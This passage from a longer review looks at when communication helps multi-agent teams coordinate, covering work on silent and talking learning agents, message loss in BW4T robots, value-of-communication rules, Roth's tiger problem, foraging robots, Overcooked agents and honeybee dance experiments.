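Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Agent Interaction and World Information for Multi-agent Coordination*, built a silent and a talking version of the same system. During training, the agents in the silent version exchange messages, and each also learns to summarize the situation from its own observations alone. Two other networks learn to reconstruct the messages and the hidden state from this summary, so the agent has to guess what its teammates would have told it. After training, the silent version drops the messages and the two networks and keeps only the summary.

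Across ten simulated driving and robotics tasks, the silent version came first in seven and the talking version in three. These results don't isolate the effect of silence, because the silent version also learned from an extra training target, and Lee and colleagues suspect that its advantage comes from what it learned about the world. In a test that increased the number of cars at an intersection, the two were nearly level with four cars (99.5% success for the silent version, 99.1% for the talking one), but with 48 cars the talking version led 91.0% to 86.6%.

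However, an agent can learn to guess a message only if its own observations give some clue to the content. A searcher on the ground floor, for example, cannot learn to work out what a colleague has just found in the attic.

Li, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Consensus Generation*, raise this objection to silent methods in general, arguing that they do much worse when each agent sees very little. Their clearest test puts three agents in separate hallways, 2, 6 and 10 steps long, that lead to the same goal. Each agent sees only its own position, and the team gets its reward only if all three arrive at the same moment. A team without any communication did worst. A team trained to form a silent consensus also did badly, because its members agreed to head for the goal but couldn't tell when the others were ready. Their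 proposed system learned to send messages only near the end of the walk.

Yet the hallway task doesn't require messages. The agents could follow the rule "wait one step from the goal, and enter on step 10". By then even an agent that started at the far end of the longest hallway has arrived, and each agent can count the steps for itself. The silent systems could have used this rule but didn't learn it. Messages do save time, because three agents that start close to the goal can enter after four steps instead of ten.

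The objection is much stronger when teammates can't predict the missing fact or infer it from anyone's behaviour. If Ana and Ben can't see each other, no convention can get them above 5. Search tasks involve many such facts, because nobody knows in advance what is in the rooms.

### When the channel fails

The remaining argument for coordinating without messages is that real channels lose and garble them. Lee and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated traffic junction, which up to ten cars have to cross without any collisions. Each car knows only its own route, so the cars rely on messages. With a perfect channel, they almost always succeed. Cutting the precision of the messages from 32 bits per number to 8 or 2 lowered performance by about 10 to 30%. Replacing the messages with random numbers lowered it by about 60%.

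The comparison shows that relying on a bad channel hurts performance. It doesn't show that a team without messages would have done better, because it didn't include one. A receiver could learn to ignore random messages, but these cars had no chance to because their messages became random only after training.

Lost messages raise a different problem, because a robot may not notice that anything is missing. Van den Oever studied this problem in a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *The performance Impact of Communication Failure in BlocksWorld for Teams*. Teams of three, five or eight robots had to deliver six blocks in a fixed order. The robots' programs differed only in how they used messages, and none checked whether messages had arrived. A run counted as a failure if it took longer than 110 seconds.

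| What the robots communicate | Average time with no messages lost | Runs finished when messages could get lost |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (a single robot) | 76.9 s | Not applicable |
| Deliveries | 52.0 s | 55% |
| Deliveries, rooms and blocks | 46.3 s | 54% |
| The same, plus negotiation over who does what (two versions) | 29.9 s and 29.3 s | 1% and nearly 0% |

The teams that gained most from messages did very badly without them. The negotiating robots often failed to deliver even the first block, because they never agreed on who should bring it. In the other teams, robots that had missed a report delivered the wrong colour, and the simulator permanently removes such blocks. On maps without spare blocks, one such mistake made the task impossible.

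The task doesn't require messages, since a single robot finishes it comfortably. The teams failed because their programs depended on every message arriving. A team designed from the start to work without messages wouldn't have this weakness.

The thesis varied the chance of losing a message from 5% to 100%, but about 28% of runs finished at every level, compared with 99.3% when nothing was lost. This lack of variation is hard to believe. In a team of three that reports only deliveries, the first five deliveries produce ten chances for a report to go missing, so at a 5% loss rate about 60% of runs should lose nothing that matters and look normal. But every successful run at that rate, in teams that reported only deliveries, took at least 52.5 seconds, longer than the average without losses. The simulation probably lost far more messages than the setting specified. The experiment is therefore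 good evidence about a channel that mostly fails, but weak evidence about one that drops the occasional message.

Van den Oever then had each robot check, on entering the drop zone, how many blocks the team had delivered and correct its own count. Wrong deliveries stopped, and the share of all runs that finished rose from 61% to 67% for the team that reported only deliveries. The negotiating teams didn't improve, because their robots still got stuck waiting for agreements that never came. For them, van den Oever suggests a time limit, after which a robot treats the negotiation as failed and tries again.

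## When a message is worth its cost

A robot that waits for an answer to its message loses time, whether or not the answer comes. On the third view, a member should send a message only if the expected gain in team reward outweighs such losses.

### The value of a message

The idea goes back to Howard, who proposed in 1966 to value information by how much it raises the expected result of the best plan. Becker, Carlin and colleagues (2009), in *Analyzing Myopic Approaches for Multi-Agent Communication*, apply it to teams. In the simplest case there are two agents, $i$ and $j$. If either starts a conversation, both reveal their situation and then follow a new plan. In slightly simplified notation, agent $i$ calculates the value of communication as

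$$\text{VoC} = \sum_{s_j} P(s_j \mid h_i)\,\big[V^*(s_i, s_j) - V(s_i, s_j)\big] - C$$

and starts a conversation if the result is positive. The terms are:

- $s_i$, the agent's own situation, and $s_j$, a situation its teammate might be in;
- $h_i$, what agent $i$ has to go on: the teammate's situation when they last talked, the time since then, and the plan the teammate has been following;
- $P(s_j \mid h_i)$, the probability that the teammate is in situation $s_j$, given all that;
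- $V(s_i, s_j)$, the reward the team can expect from now on if both carry on with the current plan;
- $V^*(s_i, s_j)$, the reward it can expect if they talk now and follow the best new plan;
- $C$, the cost of the conversation, in the same units as the reward.

The bracket is zero whenever the new plan is the same as the old one, so a message has value only if it might change what somebody does.

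### Ten rooms

Suppose Ana and Ben are looking for a target that is equally likely to be in any of ten rooms. Each can check any one room per step, and they can't see each other. The table shows how long it takes, on average, for one of them to find it.

| How they search | Mean steps to the first find |
|---|---|
| In silence, each in an independent random order | 3.85 |
| They report the rooms they have visited, and each picks the next at random from the rest | 3.25 |
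| They also announce their next rooms | 3 |
| In silence, with five rooms each by prior agreement | 3 |

In the first row, nobody has found the target before step $k$ if it is among the last $11-k$ rooms on both lists. The chance of this is $((11-k)/10)^2$, and adding these chances for $k = 1$ to 10 gives 3.85.

In the second row, they never return to an old room but may pick the same new one. With $n$ rooms left, this happens with probability $1/n$, so the expected time is

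$$E_n = 1 + \frac{1}{n}\cdot\frac{n-1}{n}\,E_{n-1} + \frac{n-1}{n}\cdot\frac{n-2}{n}\,E_{n-2} = \frac{n+3}{4}$$

which is 3.25 for ten rooms. In the last two rows they check two new rooms every step, so the find is equally likely to come at any step from 1 to 5.

Messages therefore save up to 0.85 steps against searchers who wander at random, and nothing against the best silent plan.

All this assumes that talking takes no time. *From Assumptions to Actions* (2026) models embodied agents that give up time for physical action to send a message, which arrives one step later. If Ana and Ben needed a separate step for each round of reports, the second row would rise from 3.25 to 5.5 steps, and they would do better to wander at random.

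Now suppose the target is too heavy for one person, so both have to be in the room. Whoever finds it waits there.

| How they search | Mean steps until both are there |
|---|---|
| Five rooms each, in silence | 8 |
| All ten rooms together, in silence | 5.5 |
| Five rooms each, and the finder sends "found it" | 4 |

In the silent split, the person without the target searches their own five rooms first and then the other five in random order, which takes 5 + 3 = 8 steps on average. With the message, their colleague finds the target after 3 steps on average and they need one more step to walk over, for a total of 4. The same message therefore saves 4 steps compared with this silent team and 1.5 compared with the other.

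A silent team can do better than 5.5 if Ana and Ben notice who is in a room with them. They could check separate rooms in one step and meet in a third room in the next. If Ben doesn't turn up, Ana knows that he is waiting in the room he just checked, and joins him. This brings the average down to 4.9, so the message is worth only 0.9 steps.

The formula also shows when to send a message. Suppose Ana and Ben have split the rooms and Ben finds the target at step $t$. They finish at step $t+1$ if he tells Ana and at step 8 on average if he doesn't, so the message saves an average of $8 - (t+1) = 7 - t$ steps. If its cost is equivalent to 3 steps, he breaks even at step 4 and should send it only if he finds the target earlier.

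Including the penalty for messages, this rule averages 6.8 steps, compared with 7 if the finder always sends the message and 8 if the finder never does. Searching together in silence takes only 5.5, but the rule can't produce that plan because it only chooses the best messages for a plan already given.

### When to speak, and what to say

Ben could easily work out the value of his message because he knew exactly what Ana would do without it. Roth (2007), in *Execution-Time Communication Decisions for Coordination of Multi-Agent Teams*, makes teammates predictable by requiring them to act only on information that the whole team has. An agent must ignore its own observations until it has shared them.

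In Roth's main example, two agents face two doors, with a tiger behind one and treasure behind the other. At each step, an agent can open a door or listen, and listening correctly identifies the tiger's side 70% of the time. The team earns 20 if both agents open the treasure door. It loses 50 if both open the tiger's door, 100 if they open different doors, and 2 if both listen.

Each agent keeps a tree of everything the team might have heard. After one round, the tree has four branches, for left-left, left-right, right-left and right-right. Both agents can draw the same tree because it doesn't depend on what they actually heard. Without messages they would listen forever, since the tree never favours either door. To decide whether to speak, an agent takes four steps:

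1. It finds the best joint action given the whole tree. This is what the team will do if nobody speaks.
2. It removes the branches that contradict its own observations. What remains is the tree that both agents would have after its message.
3. It finds the best joint action given the smaller tree.
4. It compares the two actions, using the smaller tree for both. If the second is better by more than the cost of a message, the agent speaks.

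An agent that has heard the tiger on the left once doesn't send a message, because it wouldn't change the joint action. After hearing the tiger on the left twice, the agent values opening the right door at 34.2 and listening again at 32.8. The message is worth about 1.5, so the agent sends it if the communication cost is lower than that. If its teammate has heard the tiger on the right twice, the teammate replies and both keep listening.

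The table shows averages over 20,000 runs of six steps. The rewards don't include the cost of messages.

| | Reward | Messages | Observations sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell everything at every step | 7.14 | 10 | 10 |
| Roth's rule | 5.31 | 1.77 | 5.13 |
| Speak at random | −2.18 | 2.31 | 5.12 |

Roth's rule earns 1.83 less reward than telling everything but sends 8.23 fewer messages, so it is the better choice if the penalty per message is above about 0.22, and the worse choice if the penalty is lower. The random team's result shows that choosing when to speak matters in this task. Timing mattered less in a task where two agents share a broadcast channel. There, Roth's rule matched the reward of telling everything (5.23) with 7.6 messages instead of 18, but agents that spoke at random earned 5.26 with 7.7 messages, although their messages contained more observations.

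An agent following this rule sends every observation it hasn't yet shared, including useless ones. One "left" and one "right" cancel out, and anything heard before a door was last opened is out of date because the tiger has moved. Roth's second algorithm instead builds the message one observation at a time, always adding the one that most strengthens the case for the new action. For example, two agents might be lost in either Colorado or Wyoming and need to meet in Denver if they are in Colorado or Cheyenne if they are in Wyoming. Both states have mountains, so a road sign for Pikes Peak, which is in Colorado, is much better evidence than a mountain, and the agent should send it first.

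Roth also points out a bias: agents share observations that would change the plan but not those that confirm it. A single misleading observation can therefore reach the team while several correct ones go unshared.

### Using news without sharing it

Having to share information before using it causes many messages of its own. A searcher who finds a corridor blocked may only need to walk around it, and nobody else has to know. Unhelkar and Shah (2016), in *ConTaCT*, dropped this requirement. Their simulated rescuers have to reach a person at a known place before a deadline, with a map that is wrong about 30% of the squares. They can see only the squares next to them. Each rescuer keeps an estimate of what the others know about the map and which routes they are following. On learning something new, it estimates the team's reward for three options:

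- $\alpha$: keep to the current route and say nothing;
- $\beta$: change its own route and say nothing;
- $\gamma$: tell everyone, so that all can plan again, and pay for the message.

It picks the best of the three options, breaking ties in favor of $\alpha$, then $\beta$, then $\gamma$. Unhelkar and Shah compared a team using this method with one that never communicates and one that lacks option $\beta$, as under Roth's requirement.

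| | 5×5 grid, 2 agents | 10×10 grid, 5 agents | 25×25 grid, 5 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of a message | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Success with ConTaCT | 84% | 70% | 35% |
| Success without option $\beta$ | 86% | 78% | 40% |
| Success in silence | 84% | 52% | 35% |
| Messages with ConTaCT | 9 | 43 | 21 |
| Messages without option $\beta$ | 46 | 112 | 53 |

Unhelkar and Shah report that ConTaCT sent over 60% fewer messages at comparable performance. The reduction in messages holds in every setting they tried, but "comparable performance" is generous, because on two of the three grids ConTaCT did exactly as well as a team that never communicated. Only the middle grid shows a clear benefit from communicating. There, ConTaCT achieved 18 of the 26 percentage points that the more talkative team gained over silence. Each setting had 50 trials (20 on the largest grid), so the gap between ConTaCT's 70%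 and the more talkative team's 78% is only four rescues and could be due to chance.

In the first two columns messages are free, so a team has no reason to limit them, and the talkative team did slightly better in both.

### Rules that look one step ahead

Calculating a message's value exactly would require considering every later chance to communicate. Most practical rules are *myopic*, meaning they value a message as if this were the only opportunity to send one. Becker and colleagues examine what goes wrong when agents also assume their teammates will never speak first.

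In one of their examples, a rover is equally likely to find sample A or sample B. If it finds B, a second rover should change its destination, which is worth 10 to the team. The first rover knows what it has found, so it values a conversation at 10 after finding B and at 0 after finding A. The second rover doesn't know, so it averages the two and gets 5. If each conversation reduces the team's reward by 4, the second rover always starts one, and the team loses 4 every time. The first rover would start one only after finding B, so the team would lose 4 only half the time.

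The second rover also fails to learn from silence. If its teammate would have called after finding B, no call means A. The same inference would help Ana and Ben. Suppose Ben sends his message only for finds before step 4, and they have agreed on the order in which he searches his rooms. If Ana finishes her own list without hearing from him, the target must be in his fourth or fifth room. She then needs 6.5 steps on average instead of 8. This lowers the average for the whole rule from 6.8 to 6.2 steps, which is still worse than searching together.

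Carlin and Zilberstein (2009) add that myopic agents talk too much because they also overlook the option of waiting and sending the message later.

Myopic agents can also talk too little. When Ana knew the floor of a heavy box and Ben knew the wing, their messages beat the convention only if both were sent. If each assumes the other will stay silent, each judges their own message worthless and sends nothing. Roth's rule is myopic in a different way, since it assumes communication will be free from the next step onwards. But Roth acknowledges that the rule also misses the combined effect of several messages.

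### How close simple rules come to the optimum

Pynadath and Tambe measured how much simple rules lose in their helicopter simulation. An escort and a transport helicopter fly to the same destination, with an enemy radar somewhere on the way. The escort destroys the radar. Until the transport knows this, it has to fly slowly and close to the ground. The escort can send one message, "clear", at a cost between 0 and 1. The transport may also notice that the radar is gone, and Pynadath and Tambe varied the probability of this from 0 to 1.

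They compared several policies for the escort. The first always sends the message, as the duty to tell in joint-intention theory would require. The second never does. The third, from Tambe's earlier system STEAM, sends it if

$$\tau\, C_{mt} > C_c$$

where $\tau$ is the probability that the transport misses the news, $C_{mt}$ a fixed estimate of the harm if it does, and $C_c$ the cost of the message. A fourth policy goes through all possible futures at the moment the radar is destroyed and makes the best decision for that moment. The table shows how much reward the simple policies lose compared with this *locally optimal* one, over all combinations of cost and visibility.

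| Policy | Average loss | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|
| Always send | 0.161 | 1.000 |
| Never send | 0.160 | 0.700 |
| STEAM, low estimate of harm | 0.063 | 0.587 |
| STEAM, medium estimate of harm | 0.083 | 0.587 |

Always sending the message and never sending it are equally bad on average. Always sending does worst when the cost is high and the transport would have noticed anyway, while never sending does worst when the cost is low and the transport sees little. STEAM's crude comparison of cost and benefit avoids about half of the loss or more. It still does badly in some cases because its decision depends only on cost and visibility, while the locally optimal escort also considers how far the transport still has to fly.

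Pynadath and Tambe also searched for the best policy overall. When the transport was likely to notice the missing radar, the best escort waited one step after destroying it and sent the message only if the transport was still flying slowly. Myopic rules overlook the option to wait, which here let the escort judge from the transport's speed whether the message was needed. The best policy gained only 0.011 on average over the locally optimal policy, and 0.120 at most. It took more than 150 minutes to compute, compared with under 5 seconds for the locally optimal one.

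### Learning under a price

Agents can also learn when to communicate if each message reduces their reward. Liu, You and Zhang (2026), in *Principled Learning-to-Communicate with Quasi-Classical Information Structures*, trained agents on a version of the tiger problem and on Grid3x3, another small benchmark. They scaled the reward per step to between 0 and 1, then subtracted 0.01, 0.05 or 0.1 for each unit of information shared. The table shows the total reward over ten steps after these deductions.

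| | Tiger | Grid3x3 |
|---|---|---|
| No extra sharing | 3.31 | 0.73 |
| Cost 0.1 | 3.37 | 0.73 |
| Cost 0.05 | 3.51 | 0.90 |
| Cost 0.01 | 3.69 | 1.03 |
| Everything shared, free | 3.87 | 0.15 |

Members of the team in the first row receive all of each other's information one step late even without paid messages, so a paid message only delivers it sooner. The agents on the grid bought no messages at 0.1 per unit, so getting the information sooner was worth less than that to them. At 0.05 per unit they spent 0.18 on messages, and at 0.01 they spent 0.22 and got about six times as much information.

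In the tiger problem, results improved as the cost of messages fell, down to a cost of zero. On the grid, agents that received everything at no cost did far worse than agents whose messages had a cost, and worse than agents with no extra sharing. As with the StarCraft teams that received all of each other's observations, the problem must be how the algorithm handled the information. The failure grew with the length of the task. Over four steps, sharing at no cost was still clearly the best option on the grid, scoring 0.48 against 0.14 without extra sharing.

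### The cost of working out the value

The main objection to the third view is that the sender has to calculate the message's value. To do this, it needs a model of what its teammates know and will do, and maintaining that model can take more resources than sending the message.

Roth's tree grows fourfold with every silent round of the tiger problem, so after ten rounds it has over a million branches. Roth avoids this growth by keeping a random sample of the branches. In the six-step version, 5,000 samples came close to the full tree's result, while 500 did clearly worse. The computation in Becker and colleagues' method grows exponentially with the number of agents. If each teammate could be in any of 100 situations, the sum in their formula has 100 terms for one teammate and 100 million for four. Marcotte, Wang and colleagues note that most methods for directly predicting a message's effect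 on team reward can handle only a few agents, states and actions.

In the tiger experiment, Roth's rule saves $8.23c$ in messages per run, where $c$ is the cost of a message, but loses 1.83 in reward. It is worth using only if all the calculation in a run costs less than $8.23c - 1.83$. A robot with a fast processor and a weak radio can easily meet this condition, but a person often can't, because thinking about what a colleague knows might take longer than saying "room 7 is empty".

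A simpler test can replace the calculation. In *Modeling Communication of Collaborative Multi-Agent System under Epistemic Planning* by Alshehri, Miller and Sonenberg (2021), an agent sends a new observation if it contradicts what the team believes and would help a teammate with its task. The agent doesn't have to assign the message a numerical value, but it still has to track its teammates' beliefs.

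Another response is that a rough estimate of a message's value is enough. An error changes the decision only if it puts the estimate on the wrong side of the cost. When Ana and Ben split the rooms, the message "found it" is worth between 2 and 6 steps. If sending it costs 0.2 steps, Ben could underestimate its value sevenfold and still make the right decision every time.

Rezazadeh, Chergui and colleagues (2026), in *Resource-Efficient Semantic Communication for Heterogeneous Agentic Teams*, simulated search-and-rescue missions over a weak radio link. Agents sent a message only if its estimated value exceeded the cost of delivering it, which is higher where reception is poor. They met the same mission targets as teams that sent similarly compact messages on a carefully tuned fixed schedule, with 1.2 to 8.5 times less use of the radio channel. The saving remained significant in 20 of 24 tests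 with reasonably accurate estimates, including some that were typically wrong by a factor of seven. An elaborate estimate that modelled how each teammate would react had no consistent advantage over simpler ones. But when estimates ignored the content of a message, the saving disappeared in the search task.

A central coordinator helped these agents with the hardest part of the problem by combining all the messages it received and broadcasting the result. Every sender therefore knew what its teammates had been told, but not what they had seen and not yet reported. The advantage remained in most settings when Rezazadeh and colleagues counted the broadcasts as communication too. A team without a coordinator would have to reconstruct that shared knowledge, and its estimates could be wrong by much more than a factor of seven. For example, if Ben doesn't know that Ana has already found the target,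 he may give a high value to a worthless report.

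## Whether the environment already shows what a message would say

A report also adds nothing if its receiver can already see the fact. Suppose Ana and Ben leave every door open behind them as they search the ten rooms for a target, and both can see all the doors from the corridor. When they picked rooms at random, reporting the ones they had visited cut the average search from 3.85 steps to 3.25. Open doors shorten the search by the same amount, so the reports no longer help. Announcing which room they will search next still helps, because an open door shows only where somebody has been.

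Biologists call coordination through traces in a shared environment *stigmergy*. Let $y$ be what the receiver can see, including any such traces, and let $m$ be the message. If $P(s \mid y, m) = P(s \mid y)$ for every state $s$ that matters to the task, the message doesn't change the receiver's best action, so its value is $-C$, where $C$ is the penalty for sending it.

A team should gain more from communicating the less its members can see for themselves. People who favour free communication and people who favour silence can therefore both be right if they have different environments in mind.

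### Carrying, consuming and mowing

Balch and Arkin compared three tasks that differ in whether the environment already shows what a message would say. One to five simulated robots worked in a square arena 64 feet wide, with obstacles on about 15% of the ground. The robots could see a target from up to 20 feet away.

- In *foraging*, they carried targets to a base. Heavier targets slowed them down, but several robots could carry one together and move faster.
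- In *consuming*, they worked on each target where it lay. Two robots needed half as long as one.
- In *grazing*, they had to cover a given share of the ground, up to 95%.

Robots that didn't communicate wandered at random, keeping apart, until they saw something to do. With *state communication*, each robot also showed one bit indicating whether it had found work, and a wandering robot that noticed a busy teammate followed it. With *goal communication*, a robot that had found a target broadcast the target's location so that teammates could head straight there. Signals carried 100 feet, farther than the diagonal of the arena.

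Balch and Arkin ran 30 random scenarios for each combination of team size and amount of work. The table shows the percentage improvement over silent robots, averaged over all combinations and for the best and worst combinations.

| Task and signal | Average | Best | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging, one bit | 16 | 66 | −5 |
| Foraging, location | 19 | 59 | −7 |
| Consuming, one bit | 10 | 46 | −9 |
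| Consuming, location | 6 | 44 | −16 |
| Grazing, one bit | 1 | 19 | 0 |
| Grazing, location | 1 | 19 | 0 |

Sending a precise location was hardly better than sending one bit. In the consuming task it was 4% worse on average and 30% worse in one setting. Balch and Arkin found this surprising and didn't explain it. With lighter targets, the average difference shrank to 1%.

In the first two tasks, following a teammate helps because the follower can share the work. An average target takes one robot 500 steps to consume. If a second robot arrives after 100 steps, the pair does the remaining 400 steps of work in 200 and finishes at step 300. If only one robot could work on a target, the follower would gain nothing by giving up its own search unless other targets were nearby.

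Balch and Arkin attribute the result for grazing to stigmergy, since the grazed ground makes signals unnecessary. But grazing differs from the other tasks in two more ways. A second robot on the same strip of grass adds nothing, and ungrazed ground is everywhere at the start, so no robot needs help finding it. A signal to follow would therefore be of little use even if grazed ground looked the same as ungrazed ground.

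A simulator could hide each robot's tracks from its teammates. Comparing those runs with runs where the tracks are visible could settle whether the tracks already provide the information a message would. Balch and Arkin considered such a comparison meaningless because implicit communication of this kind can't be "turned off", which is true on a real lawn but not in a simulator.

The gains in the other two tasks also depend on how the silent team behaves. These robots keep no map and divide up the arena only by staying away from each other. A silent team with fixed territories might have closed some of the gap.

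### Half a kitchen

Groholski, Gu and Gopalan (2026), in *Dynamic Task Allocation with Dialogue*, varied what teammates could see while keeping the task the same. Two agents share a simulated kitchen from the video game *Overcooked*, where new orders arrive while they work. Each agent sees the whole kitchen in one condition and only its own side and the counter between them in the other.

Each agent assigns a probability to every possible division of the work, such as "I chop the lettuce and you cook the potato", and updates these probabilities by watching its partner. The talking agents also announce the division they believe in whenever their uncertainty, measured by entropy, reaches 70% of its maximum. Entropy is highest when all divisions are equally likely. With four possible divisions, an agent that gives one of them 70% and the others 10% each stays silent, but it speaks if its confidence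 in the first falls to 60%, with the rest spread evenly.

When both agents could see the whole kitchen, talking made little difference in most settings. When they could see only half, the silent agents took 58.5% longer on average than the talking ones, or about 18 more time steps. The advantage of talking generally grew as the number of orders rose from one to three, and it was largest with three orders in a kitchen where each side had different tools.

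This is a more direct test than grazing because the cooks do the same work in both conditions. It is also small, with six runs per configuration and two kitchen layouts, and its messages carry no penalty and always arrive. Groholski and colleagues acknowledge that an agent speaks when it is uncertain itself, which may not be when its partner lacks information. Some messages may therefore tell the partner what the partner already knows.

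### Robots with lamps

The gains that Balch and Arkin found in simulation proved hard to reproduce with real robots. In *Communication strategies in Multi-Robot Search and Retrieval*, Rybski, Larson and colleagues built four Lego robots and had them bring nine targets back to a base in a 7-by-8-metre arena. All the targets lay together in the farthest corner. A robot could detect a target from about 70 centimetres, but could see a teammate's lamp from up to 2.9 metres.

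The experiment compared silent robots with robots that signalled with a lamp in one of two ways. In the first, a robot switched its lamp on while picking up a target. In the second, a robot already carrying a target stopped when it came across another and kept its lamp on for 10, 20 or 30 seconds. Any robot looking for a target headed for the light.

Rybski and colleagues describe both as stigmergy, but the lamp is a deliberate signal and leaves no trace once it is off. The experiment is therefore better evidence about simple messages than about environmental cues.

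Teams with lamps were slightly faster on average, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The strongest result among the four signalling strategies, for the 20-second lamp, fell just short of significance. With only five runs per strategy, a modest benefit could easily have gone undetected. Rybski and colleagues also report that completion times became more consistent.

One robot was enough for each target, so a newcomer couldn't help with the load. It could benefit only from the other targets in the corner, and it often didn't reach them. A robot facing the wrong way might not notice the lamp in time. A robot that did arrive might bump into its teammate, and its obstacle-avoidance routine could then turn it away from the target. Rybski and colleagues estimated that robots lost 1 second to such interference with a 10-second lamp, 6 seconds with a 20-second lamp and 14 seconds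 with a 30-second lamp. A robot also delivers nothing while it stands still with its lamp on.

The silent robots searched at random. A robot that remembered the corner and returned to it after each delivery would have been a much stronger baseline.

### Scrambled dances

Honeybees offer a test outside the laboratory. A forager that has found good flowers sends what this report calls a belief message by dancing on the comb, which hangs vertically in the dark. She walks in a figure of eight and waggles her abdomen along the straight middle stretch. Other bees learn the food's direction relative to the sun from the angle between this stretch and the vertical, and its distance from the timing of the dance.

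In *The role of communication in the foraging process of social bees*, Dornhaus (2002) removed the directions from the bees' dances by laying the combs flat. Without gravity as a reference, the bees dance in random directions, but a view of the sky through a window lets them indicate directions again. Dornhaus covered or uncovered the window every two days and weighed the hives daily, since changes in weight mostly reflect how much nectar the bees bring in. Each site had two colonies of about 5,000 bees.

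| Median daily change in hive weight | With directions | Without directions | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tropical forest, India | +5 g | −65 g | Yes |
| Farmland and meadows, Germany | 0 g | −40 g | No |
| Mediterranean shrubland, Spain | −60 g | −75 g | No |

In India, the hives gained weight on only a seventh as many days when the bees had no directions, even though the bees flew about as much. A median of 699 bees left the hive during an hour of counting on days without directions, compared with 759 on days with them.

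Dornhaus suggests that the distribution of food explains the difference between the sites. Maps drawn from the bees' dances showed more clustered feeding sites in the tropics than in temperate regions. In India, the average distance from one feeding site to its nearest neighbour was about half what a random scatter would give. Where flowers are everywhere, a bee can find some without help, much as a robot can find grass to cut on an unmown lawn.

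The German result is weaker evidence for this than it looks. The 40-gram difference there wasn't statistically significant, but it is more than half the difference in India. Daily changes were as large as 700 grams in either direction, so the experiment could have missed a real benefit, as Dornhaus acknowledges.

Switching the hives back and forth causes another problem. A bee that learns of a good patch from a dance may return to it for days, including days when the dances give no directions. The food she collects on those days then counts towards the results for dances without directions. Schürch and Grüter (2014), in *Dancing Bees Improve Colony Foraging Success as Long-Term Benefits Outweigh Short-Term Costs*, simulated 300 foragers for 48 days. In colonies that kept the same treatment throughout, directions raised the energy gained by 2.5% when food was plentiful and by 21.6% when it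 was sparse. When the colonies switched every two days, as in Dornhaus's experiment, a benefit appeared only when food was sparse, and it was only 4.4%.

The field experiments therefore probably underestimated the value of the dance. But the simulation supports the idea that this value depends on the food supply, since directions were worth almost nine times as much when food was sparse.

Later field results are mixed. In temperate farmland, colonies without directions collected as much nectar as others but 40% less pollen, according to *Combined effects of waggle dance communication and landscape heterogeneity*. Contrary to expectation, the benefit of the dance didn't depend on how varied the landscape was. In later experiments involving Grüter, colonies without directions produced 29% more honey, and their foraging flights lasted eight minutes longer, according to Mainz University's *Honeybees'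 waggle dance no longer useful in some cultivated landscapes*. A dance can take up to five minutes, which is a long time to spend if bees can find flowers on their own.

Researchers also disagree about which kind of food supply makes directions most valuable. In a simulation described in *Benefits of recruitment in honey bees*, directions helped most when patches were poor, few and variable, and could do harm when food was dense. A field study of five habitats, *How habitat affects the benefits of communication in collectively foraging honey bees* (2012), found the largest benefit where many plant species were in bloom and patches held many flowers. The two results are at least roughly consistent on variation, because a habitat with many species is likely to have both good and bad patches, so a bee needs to know which patch is worth the flight as well as where to find one.

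Donaldson-Matasci and Dornhaus (2014), in *Dance Communication Affects Consistency, but Not Breadth, of Resource Use*, offer a possible reason why large patches matter. They identified the pollen that six colonies brought home in the Arizona desert. Colonies whose dances gave directions used the same plants more consistently, while those without directions were more likely to bring back rare, new types of pollen. Colonies that explored more tended to collect less pollen, but only where patches held many flowers. In such places, a bee that keeps exploring passes up a lot of food at a known site.

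Bees without directions can still get other information, such as the smell of flowers on a returning forager. *Network-based diffusion analysis reveals context-specific dominance of dance communication in foraging honeybees* (Hasenjager, Hoppitt and Leadbeater, 2020) traced which kind of contact led bees to a feeding site. Nearly all bees recruited to a new site relied on the dance, while bees going back to a site they already knew relied mainly on smell. A familiar scent was enough to show these returning bees that the old site had food again, so directions added little.

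### An open door

A trace can also reveal only part of a finding. Bumblebees do not dance to show where food is. When a successful forager returns, she unloads her nectar and spreads a scent that alerts the others. They learn that there is food, how good it is and what it smells like. To find out whether they also learn where it is, Dornhaus trained two foragers to visit a feeder 100 metres west of the nest and put identical feeders to the north and south. The recruits arrived in equal numbers at all three, so the new nectar in the nest had prompted them to go out without indicating where the food was.

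The kitchen counter has similar limits. A cook who finds a chopped tomato there can infer that the hidden side of the kitchen has a knife and a supply of tomatoes, but not what the partner has started since putting it down. If the partner announces the new task, the cook learns this and can also infer what is on the hidden side, because a partner who promises to make a salad alone must have the ingredients.

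In a search, an open door shows that somebody has been in the room. Whether this replaces a message depends on what the team is looking for. Suppose Ana and Ben need a red block and then a blue one. Ana searches five of the ten rooms, leaves their doors open, and finds the red block in the fifth. While she carries it to the base, Ben starts looking for the blue block, which is equally likely to be in any of the ten rooms. Ana may have seen it in one of the rooms she searched and left it there, but the open doors don't show whether she did.

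Ben can learn all he needs to know about the red block from the open doors, because Ana would have taken it with her if she had found it. But open doors don't help him decide where to look for the blue block. The table shows how many rooms he has to enter on average.

| What Ben has to go on | Blue block in a room Ana searched | Blue block in another room | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
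| Open doors, which he leaves until last | 8 | 3 | 5.5 |
| A message if Ana has seen the block, but no open doors | 1 | 5.5 | 3.25 |
| Open doors, and a message if Ana has seen the block | 1 | 3 | 2 |

The open doors alone don't save him any steps. If he takes an open door to mean the room is empty, he does worst in exactly the cases where Ana could have helped him. But once she is willing to speak, he can rule out every room with an open door when she says nothing. This saves 1.25 steps on average compared with having her message alone. She needs to speak only half the time, and she doesn't have to list the rooms she has searched.

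Ana could also write "blue" on the door. The writing would be a trace in the environment, but also explicit communication, because she put it there deliberately. Unlike a radio message, it would work only if Ben could see the door.

The ordered tasks in BW4T are similar to the search for the blue block, but the robots get even less information from their surroundings. They pass many blocks that the team will need only later, and they can't tell from outside a room whether a teammate has searched it. Messages can therefore give them a lot of information that they can't get from the building.

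## What is worth telling, findings or intentions

A robot leaving room B4 can tell its teammates what it found there or where it is going next. Experiments in BW4T have produced conflicting results about which helps more. Singh and colleagues report that Harbers, van Riemsdijk and Jonker (2012), in *Measuring sharedness of mental models and its relation to team performance*, found that sharing intentions helped teams more than sharing world knowledge when blocks had to be delivered in a fixed order. Two years later, Wei and colleagues found the opposite, also for ordered deliveries.

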